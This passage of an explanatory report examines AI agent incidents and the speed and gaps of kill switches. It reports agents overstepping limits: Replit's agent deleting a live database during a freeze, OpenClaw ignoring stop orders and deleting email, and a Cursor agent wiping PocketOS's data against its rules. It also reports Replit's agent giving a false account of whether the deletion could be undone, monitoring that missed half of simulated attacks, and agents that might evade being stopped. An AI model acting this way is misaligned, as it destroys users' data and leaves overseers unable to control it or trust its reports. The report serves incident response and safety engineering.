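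The best chance to stop the export manually came in the four and a half days before it, when an alert about a login from an unfamiliar address could have prompted someone to disable the account. An automatic restriction could have stopped the attacker sooner. Salesloft later told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of internet addresses, and the attacker used others. If Cloudflare had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's addresses, the attacker would probably have failed at the first login. Cloudflare now recommends such address restrictions, along with alerts for large exports.

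### Who found out late

Cloudflare learned of the breach six days after the attacker copied its data and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Salesloft posted a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that it concerned Cloudflare's account. Revoking the tokens closed the connection, but for those three days Cloudflare did not know that it had to look for stolen passwords and keys.

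The attacker took the text of Cloudflare's support cases, into which some customers had pasted logs and keys that could give access to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Its customers learned of the theft on 2 September, 16 days after it happened. They had to wait for Salesloft, Cloudflare's supplier, to investigate and tell Cloudflare, and then for Cloudflare to investigate and tell them.

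Elastic, a software company, received no notification that it had been affected. It began investigating after the public disclosure of 26 August because it knew it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the email integration had exposed one account.

Salesloft's early notices understated the scope of the breach. In a statement that IT Brew (2025) dates to 25 August, the company reported no evidence of continuing malicious activity and told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Three days later, Google confirmed the email theft and advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft may have reported what it knew at the time, but a customer that relied on the first notice would have left its other connections open. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who check only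 the known targets can let an incident continue elsewhere.

Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce too early. It gave instructions in a notice on 20 August, while the investigation was still going on. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. NIST advises fixing the root cause before returning a system to use, which would have meant keeping the connection closed.

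### The customers caught by the wider stop

Salesforce's decision of 28 August also disconnected customers of Salesloft's main sales platform, even though Salesloft had found no evidence of malicious activity in that platform's integrations. Salesforce called this a precaution, and it was a reasonable one while the extent of the breach was uncertain.

Some customers noticed the disconnections before they got an explanation. According to Salesloft's public incident log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the company acknowledged reports of disconnections at 15:59 Eastern time but did not explain until 18:42 that Salesforce had disabled the integrations. In those nearly three hours, a customer could easily have searched its own systems for a fault.

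Salesloft then explained which functions still worked and how to import contacts from a file instead. It restored the integration on 7 September, ten days after the cut-off, but its staff had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of records before reconnecting that customer.

Salesloft's own AI agents kept running during the interruption, using the last data copied from Salesforce and newer activity recorded in Salesloft. An agent that summarised sales deals had only the copied data, so its summaries could be up to ten days out of date. A customer might want to pause such an agent as well, even though nobody had attacked it, because employees could easily assume its summaries were current.

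## Agents that did the damage before their users could stop them: Replit in 2025 and cases from 2026

AI agents have also done damage on their own, without a faulty update as at CrowdStrike or a thief as at Salesloft. They used access that their users had given them or left available. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In February 2026, an email agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's messages after she told it to stop, and in April another coding agent erased a small company's database with one command.

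### Replit: a code freeze made of words

Replit's customers build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes the code and runs it on Replit's platform. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Some reports date the deletion to 18 July, but in an X post that day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin dated it to the day before.

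The freeze seems to have consisted only of instructions to the agent. According to SaaStr, these included eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent still went on changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for development and live data, so a mistake during development could destroy real records. SaaStr considered whether it was at fault and said it had never expected the two to share a database.

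The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not undo the deletion. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that returned a project to an earlier checkpoint and reversed database changes. Lemkin found on 19 July that the rollback worked and restored all the records, according to Particle News. He had gone up to two days without data that he could have recovered at any time. The Stack was rather unsympathetic to him for believing the agent over the guide. This is partly fair, but people use the product mainly through the agent, and most people who had just lost a database would ask it first.

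Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took responsibility on 20 July. He wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of the incident, NDTV reported. He added that Replit had backups that a user could restore with one click.

Replit started separating development databases from live ones that weekend. It released the separation first as a beta for new apps, with the rest to follow, and the two kinds of database have run on different infrastructure since December 2025, according to Replit's documentation. The company also added Plan Mode, which lets users discuss and outline work with the agent without changing the code, according to its announcement on PulseAugur. Particle News lists two further changes: enforced code freezes and a better search of Replit's documentation, which might have turned up the rollback feature.

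Of these changes, the separate databases would have helped Lemkin most, because they protect live records even when the agent disregards every instruction.

### The email agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to fit what the model can process at once. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting emails.

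Willison also describes Yue's screenshot of what came next. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there. Stopping it took at least two minutes from her first order, and would have taken far longer if she had been out of the house.

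The evidence is mostly Yue's own account. AIChief notes that TechCrunch could not verify it independently, and PC Gamer wondered whether it was real. Reports also differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The command in the screenshot would have spared recent messages, so "entire" is probably too strong. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

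OpenClaw did have a way to stop the agent by message. Someone replied to Yue on X that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and PC Gamer noted that she never sent that word alone. The program around the model aborts the run if a message exactly matches a phrase on a list. Her longer messages apparently did not match. OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list in a release numbered for 24 February, the day after she posted, adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" and allowing for exclamation marks. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three orders she typed.

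A longer list helps, but a panicking user still has to think of a phrase that is on it, and "Stop deleting my emails" is not. By default, OpenClaw passes any unlisted message sent during a run to the model as guidance for its next step. The documented way to end a background process is to ask the agent to run a kill command, which is little help if the agent is already ignoring requests.

### Why typing "stop" is unreliable

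An order typed to an agent normally becomes one more piece of text for the model to process, alongside the original task and the results of the agent's earlier actions. The model may give the order little weight, or the order may be lost from that text, as Yue's was. Lemkin's eleven warnings failed even though nothing suggests that the program had removed them.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports a similar failure in December 2025 by Cursor, another coding agent. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how the product enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. A planning mode like this or Replit's is a safeguard only if the software blocks the agent's actions, because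 a model can ignore an instruction to hold back.

*When the agent has already acted*, by the law firm Bristows, also concludes that an order sent through the conversation the agent is already mishandling is not a kill switch. Typing "stop" is still worthwhile because it takes a second and sometimes works, but the customer should cut off the agent's access at the same time.

Bristows also warns against treating an agent's account of its own conduct as evidence, and gives the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback as an example. The same caution applies to an agent's message that it has stopped.

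### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane says the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes.

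The agent sent Railway one request that, within nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands.

No one could have stopped this by hand. Someone watching the screen would have needed a few seconds to read the command and understand that it affected live data. Ending the agent's process in the fourth second would probably not have helped, because Railway's servers were by then carrying out the request.

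In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab partly blames the customer's settings, because the key gave access to everything in the account and Railway already offered narrower ones. This contradicts Crane's earlier claim that Railway had no way to limit keys. Both accounts agree that Railway did little to steer customers to the right key. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the job needed.

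He also concedes a fault in Railway's own design. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its part in the deletion when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) appeared a few days later.

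### Limits that do not depend on a quick reaction

Another case from 2026 shows that having time to react may not be enough. On the evening of 26 February, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new items and cancelled the command.

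Grigorev then had the agent delete the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old file across, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent proposed finishing the job with a "destroy" command, which seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But the old file listed the live course platform, and the command deleted the platform's database, network and automatic backups. He knew how to stop the agent, having done so earlier that evening, but saw no reason to this time.

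He blames himself. The agent had recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Several limits, set up in advance, could have prevented or reduced the damage in these cases. Each has a weakness of its own.

| Limit | Where it would have helped | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Replit, where both used one database | A key may work on both, as at PocketOS |
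| Keys restricted to one kind of task | PocketOS, where a key for web domains could delete a database | The customer may pick a broad key because it is easier to create |
| Approval before any deletion | PocketOS, where nobody saw the request | The person may misunderstand what they are approving, as Grigorev did |
| A delay before deletion takes effect | PocketOS, where 48 hours would have been ample | Nobody notices in time, or one route has no delay |
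| Backups that the agent cannot delete | PocketOS and DataTalks.Club | The backup may be out of date, or nobody has tried restoring it |

Grigorev has since adopted most of these. He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and every night an automatic job builds a database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He has also turned on AWS's deletion protection, though he points out that anyone who disables it can still delete the database. An agent with broad enough permissions could presumably do the same. His most drastic change was to stop letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself, so he loses much of the convenience he was using the agent for.

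A delay may be the least disruptive of these limits for the shop with the refund agent. If the agent's refunds waited an hour before going to Stripe, an employee who spotted a bad batch in that time could cancel it. Shoppers would hardly notice, since refunds usually take days to reach a bank account.

### Whose help the recovery needed

Lemkin's agent and database both came from Replit, so one company could help with both. At PocketOS, the agent came from Cursor and the model from Anthropic, but only Railway could restore the lost data. Even excellent incident terms in a contract with Cursor would not have obliged Railway to help.

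Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, by his account, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

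Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site backups in case a data centre fails, but that the deletion had made them look unavailable on screen. On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Much of the delay came from a misunderstanding in customer support. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson said that a support engineer had believed someone was already working on the ticket, and that the matter was resolved after Crane contacted the chief executive directly. Suppliers should give small companies a more reliable way to get help than contacting the chief executive through social media.

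The rental firms were in an even weaker position. They were PocketOS's customers and had probably never dealt with Railway, but their Saturday bookings depended on how quickly Railway's support team responded.

Grigorev opened a ticket with AWS late that night, got no answer, and upgraded to a support plan that promised a response within one hour and added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in about 40 minutes and found a backup that he could not see in his AWS account. An engineer spent up to an hour on the phone with him before passing the case to an internal team. Grigorev spent part of the day planning for the permanent loss of two and a half years of coursework before AWS restored the backup, 24 hours after the deletion. He had paid for a faster reply, but nothing in his description of the incident suggests that AWS had promised to keep such a copy or to restore it.

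Data can also become unrecoverable while a user waits for help. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a post on Replit's user forum, a developer wrote that an agent had deleted a customer's database twice and that a support ticket had been open for 24 hours. The developer feared that the period for restoring the data would end before anyone answered. This is one person's account, and another forum member questioned whether the agent had acted without a prompt. But the worry is reasonable wherever backups expire, so a user's first message to the host should ask it to preserve every copy of the data, even before anyone knows how to restore it.

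A contract can require help with restoration, but the customer needs that promise from whichever company holds the data. Bristows adds that the customer should settle beforehand who pays when an outside company must help undo what the agent did.

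## What agent kill switches stop, and how fast

Limits set in advance could have prevented most of the damage at Replit and PocketOS. But a company cannot foresee every mistake, so it also needs a way to stop an agent that is already working. Vendors now sell kill switches for this purpose. A kill switch has to block new tasks, halt the running process, revoke the agent's credentials, stop any sub-agents and scheduled jobs, resolve actions already in progress and confirm that nothing is still running. Some of these steps take milliseconds and others can take an hour or more, so the total stop time depends on the slowest step.

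### Blocking new tasks and halting the process

Many companies control software features with flags, which are settings that a program looks up while it runs. The supplier could stop the refund agent from taking new cases by switching its flag to "off", but the program may keep using the old setting for a while. TianPan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's blog post, traces a flag change through a typical system. Sending the change takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to servers in other regions takes another one to three seconds. A cache may then serve the old setting for 30 to 60 seconds, and the agent's program may check for a new one only every 60 seconds. If the change just misses both the cache's refresh and the program's check, the agent carries on for about two minutes, which costs about $480 at the earlier example's rate of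 $240 a minute. These delays come from common default settings, not measurements of one product. Companies chose those defaults for uses in which a minute's delay does little harm.

The post recommends several switches of different speeds. If the flag service pushes changes straight into the program's memory, the program can react within a few seconds. An ordinary flag takes up to about a minute, and releasing a new version of the software without the agent takes minutes to tens of minutes. On-call instructions should give the expected time for each switch, so that staff know when to stop waiting and try the next one. Someone also has to keep measuring these times, because another team may add a cache or change the checking interval without thinking of the kill switch. TianPan.co suggests a timed drill every quarter.

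If the program checks the flag only at the start of each case, the agent will finish the cases it has already begun, so someone also needs to halt the process. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a command that ends one session of an agent running on Microsoft's servers and returns a success code, which does not show what the session had already sent to other companies. A shop with 200 open conversations, each in its own session, would have to send the command 200 times.

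Some programs finish their pending requests before they shut down. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* gives a default limit of 30 seconds for this. Workato's "agent" is ordinary software that connects systems, but an AI agent's program may work the same way. The wait protects data during routine maintenance, but during an incident the pending requests may be the ones that need to be stopped, such as mistaken refunds. The supplier should therefore also offer an immediate halt and state which kind of stop its button triggers.

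### Why a cancelled token can still work

An agent often proves its identity with an access token, a digital pass from an identity provider such as Microsoft Entra. The service that receives the token usually checks its signature and expiry time, but does not check with the identity provider that the account is still active. If an agent gets a one-hour token at 14:25 and an administrator disables its account at 14:30, the agent cannot get another token, but it can use the old one until 15:25.

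Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the security risk. It now offers continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which its identity system, Entra, notifies a service when an administrator disables an account, so that the service can refuse tokens that have not yet expired.

| What happens | How long access may continue |
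|---|---|
| An administrator disables the account, without CAE | Until the token expires, by default up to 1 hour |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions, with CAE | Up to 15 minutes, though Microsoft aims for near real time |
| A request comes from outside the permitted internet addresses, with CAE | No delay |
| An administrator changes an access policy or group membership | Up to 1 day, or 2 hours for some policy updates |

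An administrator in a hurry should therefore revoke the agent's sessions first and edit its permissions later.

A drawback of CAE is that tokens in its sessions can last up to 28 hours, because services are supposed to be notified when something goes wrong. Microsoft says that this does not affect security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) considers that reasonable only if all applications use CAE, which they do not. It cites tests by Niklas Karner of the German security company ERNW, who found that only 33 of 740 tokens for Microsoft's own services were CAE tokens. Some Microsoft programs requested ordinary tokens even when the service supported CAE, and neither Entra nor the service required CAE tokens.

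Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), which can end access before a token expires, is more limited for software accounts than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for software accounts covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. It excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud creates and maintains for programs. An agent that uses a managed identity or calls another service could keep its access until its token expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 Microsoft post with "Instant revocation" in its title. A customer who read only that title would expect more than the documentation promises.

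The AI agent kill switch from Okta, another identity provider, has a similar gap. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but the ones it holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Okta plans automatic triggers but has not yet released them, so it tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and written instructions.

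The shop can often avoid these delays by cancelling the key at the platform where the agent is doing harm. If Stripe checks the key on every request, it can start refusing the agent's requests almost as soon as the key is cancelled. The shop should test this with a spare key before relying on it.

### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and in-flight actions

An agent can hand parts of its work to other agents, which may run in separate processes with their own credentials, so halting the first agent does not necessarily halt the others. A schedule or an incoming message can also restart the agent hours later unless someone turns off that trigger. Most of the delay at this step comes from finding all the agents, jobs and triggers involved, so the supplier should keep a current list of them for each deployment.

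*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that makes the search for forgotten sub-agents less urgent. A control program on each computer prevents any sub-agent from having more permissions than the agent that created it. The program can also set a deadline and end any task that runs past it, so a forgotten sub-agent stops by itself.

The tests also measured whether a stop order could take effect before in-flight actions completed. At the busiest of three sites, 1% of control commands took more than about 2.3 seconds to arrive and take effect, long enough for an action to complete. But cancelling queued actions would have achieved little, because the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alert came. They had not yet done the work that would have led to the other 75.

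The shop has to check Stripe's records to determine the status of each refund that was in progress. If the connection fails after the agent sends a request, the agent's log may show an error even though Stripe has issued the refund. An employee who trusts the log might then refund the shopper a second time.

### Confirming the stop

In Airlock, each site applies the stop command and reports the point its activity log had reached at that moment. The central controller confirms the stop only after it has received each site's log up to its reported point and checked that no affected work can still reach a protected device or system. This took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests and at most 0.55 seconds in 90% of them.

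The method did not scale well. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over as many as 63 simulated sites, the logs arrived up to 91 seconds late. Airlock correctly did not confirm a stop in any of those 22 runs, because harmful actions got through in 21 of them. A supplier's dashboard should be able to show "stop not confirmed" as well as "on" and "off", and staff who see that status should revoke the agent's keys elsewhere.

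In a test with real lamps, the researchers also checked Airlock's log against a separate record, the history kept by the home-automation software. All 1,870 changes in the lamps matched a command that Airlock had allowed, and none of the 704 commands it had held back reached a lamp. The shop could run a similar check by watching the list of payments in its Stripe account for several minutes after a stop.

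### What the commercial products cut off

An agent that cannot reach its model cannot choose new actions. Two of the new commercial switches cut this connection at a gateway, a checkpoint that the agent's requests to the model pass through.

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, says its Agent Kill Switch lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one agent or an entire company account, and reverse the stop with one command. It also says a blocked agent cannot get around the stop by retrying or taking another route. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

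The product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, lists conditions that the advertising leaves out. The customer must install the switch separately on each gateway, and an agent can still reach the model through any gateway that was missed. The switch works only on gateways that the customer runs itself, and each agent needs its own registered identity so that the switch blocks the right one.

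MuleSoft also sells a detector that flags suspicious behaviour, but a person must review each flag and decide whether to quarantine the agent. By default, the detector waits an hour before repeating the same kind of alert about the same agent, so staff who miss the first alert may not get another for an hour. Customers can shorten this interval to a minute. MuleSoft describes the quarantine as instant, but that is a vendor's claim and excludes the review time.

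CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. In September, a company executive had told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch in the form customers might expect. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, a security product for AI agents, and blocks an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or another company's. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for wider containment. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), CrowdStrike is still developing controls for the agent's computer, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. The company says it will soon be able to end an agent's process on a computer but has given no date.

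Blocking the model leaves the agent's credentials valid. If the model has already requested 50 refunds, the agent's program can send them all to Stripe without contacting the model again. A customer whose kill switch blocks the model still needs to revoke the agent's credentials.

| Product | What it cuts off | Who uses it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Model access at every gateway where the customer has installed it | An operator, after reviewing a flag | Actions already begun; requests through other gateways |
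| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Model access through a connected gateway | The customer's security team | The agent's program; any credentials it holds |
| Okta for AI Agents | New access tokens | An administrator, in three steps | Use of existing tokens, unless someone revokes them |
| Microsoft session stop | One session of a hosted agent | Anyone with access to the command | Other sessions; requests already sent |

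NVIDIA announced a different kind of control, the Open Agent Safety Platform, in September 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says the platform runs each agent in a sealed-off environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave it. Separate hardware should make the control harder for a misbehaving agent to disable. But the platform would mostly help whoever runs the agent's computers, which for a hosted agent is the supplier.

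### Restricting an agent by degrees

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows and AI agents, argues against treating the kill switch as a simple on-off button. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre, the company's vice president for AI platform security. Pitre said that an agent that stops producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. But she said a company should "pull the plug" on an agent that is allowed to offer discounts of 10% and starts giving 100% after someone feeds it a malicious instruction.

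Pitre wants companies to know which business processes depend on an agent before they stop it. ServiceNow sells a product that maps these dependencies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, stopping an agent that screens payments can cause an incident of its own. ServiceNow can also remove an agent's excessive permissions while the agent keeps running.

The weakness of this approach is that staff may lose time deciding how strongly to respond. The shop could decide in advance that an employee who sees one odd refund lowers the automatic refund limit to zero and lets the agent keep answering questions. If there are several odd refunds, the employee revokes the Stripe key. If the agent is also giving shoppers false information or behaving in a way nobody understands, the employee halts it completely. When in doubt, staff should choose the stronger measure, because the shop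 can apologise for slow replies more easily than it can recover money.

MuleSoft similarly argues that operators can act on a suspicion because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. The time lost depends on how they stopped the agent. Microsoft warns that when an administrator disables a user's account and quickly re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that the account is enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A customer should time the restart as well as the stop, because employees who expect a long interruption will hesitate to stop the agent.

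### When other agents have already used the faulty data

Stopping the right agent may not be enough if other agents have already read its output. Airlock records which agent read what, so when an alert identifies a faulty piece of data, the system can trace everything that depended on it. It can then pause every affected task while leaving other work running, or remove only the permissions through which harm could occur.

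Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a faulty schedule. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. A third agent controlled two other devices and never used the schedule. In some runs the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, and in others 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The table gives the average results per run after the late alert.

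| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the error | Correct answers | Commands from the unrelated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock: pause all affected work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock: remove only the lamp permission | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

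Blocking the schedule was useless at this point because the assistant already had the error in its memory. Stopping the whole team and using Airlock both prevented the wrong lamp commands and left the unrelated agent running. Stopping the team also ended the assistant's service. Airlock blocked less, so the assistant kept responding, but it gave no correct answers. The researchers had chosen to protect the devices and not the replies. A shop might make the opposite choice, because a confident wrong answer about a refund could do more harm than no answer.

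After the early alert, the simplest response, blocking the schedule before the assistant read it, worked best. It prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct, while both versions of Airlock averaged only nine correct answers. They matched the simple block only in the one run out of five where their stop took effect before the assistant's first read. A fast, crude stop can therefore work better than a precise one that takes effect slightly later.

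Airlock did better in a larger test, in which agents built on language models prepared three real meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The researchers corrupted a booking, and the model that read it accepted the error in every run. Without containment, agents using the Qwen model carried out 60 wrong actions after the alerts, such as setting lamps for the wrong meeting. With either version of Airlock, agents carried out no wrong actions after the alerts, whichever model they used. When the error entered through the main planner, pausing all affected work stopped the assistant from answering questions. The narrower cut let it answer five of six correctly, because only one concerned the corrupted booking.

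The study also compared Airlock with the stop functions in two common tools for building multi-agent systems. A2A is Google's protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, and LangGraph is a framework from LangChain. In these tests, simple programs stood in for the models so that every method faced the same faults. A run counted as clean if no harmful action occurred after the alert.

| Stop function | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
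|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty data | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: narrowest cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

A third LangGraph method, which blocks the faulty step and then resumes, was clean in only 6 of 18 runs. Returning to a checkpoint stopped the harm, but LangGraph then had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems. A refund agent that repeated actions this way could pay some shoppers twice.

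The team that built Airlock produced these results, and the test conditions favored it in some ways. The alerts in the main comparisons always identified the source of the fault correctly. Every agent also had to send its messages and actions through Airlock's control program and had no credentials of its own for the devices. Few companies run their agents this way, and a shop whose agent connects directly to Stripe could not use Airlock without rebuilding that connection. Among the ordinary functions, canceling everything is the safer choice for such a shop, although it loses work.

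### Asking the agent to repair the damage

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests a method in which the agent detects and responds to incidents itself. After certain actions, the agent checks a condition written in plain language, such as whether someone has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it follows instructions to undo the damage, ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar actions.

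They measured the time for each stage with three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Agent | Checking for an incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Agent in a simulated home | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Browser agent | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The first two stages together took between 17 and 38 seconds, much less than most people would need to notice and respond. The agents detected more than 90% of incidents and raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

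The check begins only after an action has finished. At PocketOS, where one command destroyed the database within nine seconds, the check would have started too late. In the tests, the coding agent deleted sensitive files in eight tasks, and the system detected all eight deletions. The researchers did not score the repairs because nobody could restore the files. The new rule could only help prevent another deletion.

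AIR is not a kill switch, because it depends on the agent that has just made the mistake. Like a typed order to stop, it can fail if the model misjudges the situation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less reliable on complex tasks and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person. It could still help with small, reversible errors, as long as the customer has a separate way to cut off the agent's access.

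### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Ending an agent's process is usually the fastest way to stop it, but this can erase its working memory. Bristows warns that an agent's context and half-finished work may exist only in temporary storage. The customer may need that material to answer a regulator, deal with a claim or find out which shoppers received wrong refunds.

The firm advises companies to decide in advance, for each type of agent, how to resolve the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the agent quickly, and to build that decision into the switch. The switch should save the agent's state before halting it, so that the person who uses it does not have to choose between the two.

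But saving the state takes time, and NIST warns in its guide against delaying containment to collect evidence. The shop can reduce this conflict by first revoking the agent's access to Stripe and Shopify, which stops the refunds but leaves the process and its memory intact. The supplier then freezes the process, saves a copy of its memory and shuts it down. The copying should have a time limit, perhaps one minute, after which the supplier shuts the process down anyway. If the agent can do serious harm through routes that nobody can close quickly, the supplier should halt it first and accept the loss of evidence.

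The saved copy may contain shoppers' personal details and working keys, as the support cases stolen from Cloudflare did, so the supplier has to store it securely.

Records kept outside the agent survive even a sudden shutdown. Airlock logs what each agent read and did. MuleSoft says its switch keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened, when, and what the stop affected. The customer could use this record to help show that it acted promptly, but not to explain why the agent had started approving the wrong refunds.

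### The objection that kill switches do not contain incidents

Some security writers think companies rely too heavily on these switches. In a TechRadar opinion article, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argues that the kill switch is obsolete but containment still works. The evidence partly supports this view. The thief who used Drift's access to Cloudflare's data finished the main export in under four minutes, and the smart-home test showed that faulty data can keep causing harm after someone blocks its source.

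A switch is also useless until someone notices the problem, and automatic monitoring can miss a lot. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic gave its monitoring system ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so a run of odd refunds would probably be easier to spot.

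A more capable agent might try to avoid being stopped. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, partly because powerful AI systems run on many computers and cannot be shut off at a single point. Zhan and colleagues excluded agents that adapt to get around the controls, so their results do not show whether such agents could be stopped. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. These chips might give governments a stronger kill switch, but they would not help a shop stop a faulty refund agent.

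A kill switch is still useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on one alone. Airlock contains faults by pausing tasks and revoking permissions, which are small-scale kill switches. Preset limits and switches also deal with different mistakes. The refund agent's caps allow small refunds that break the returns policy, so when an employee notices a series of these, only a stop will prevent the next one.

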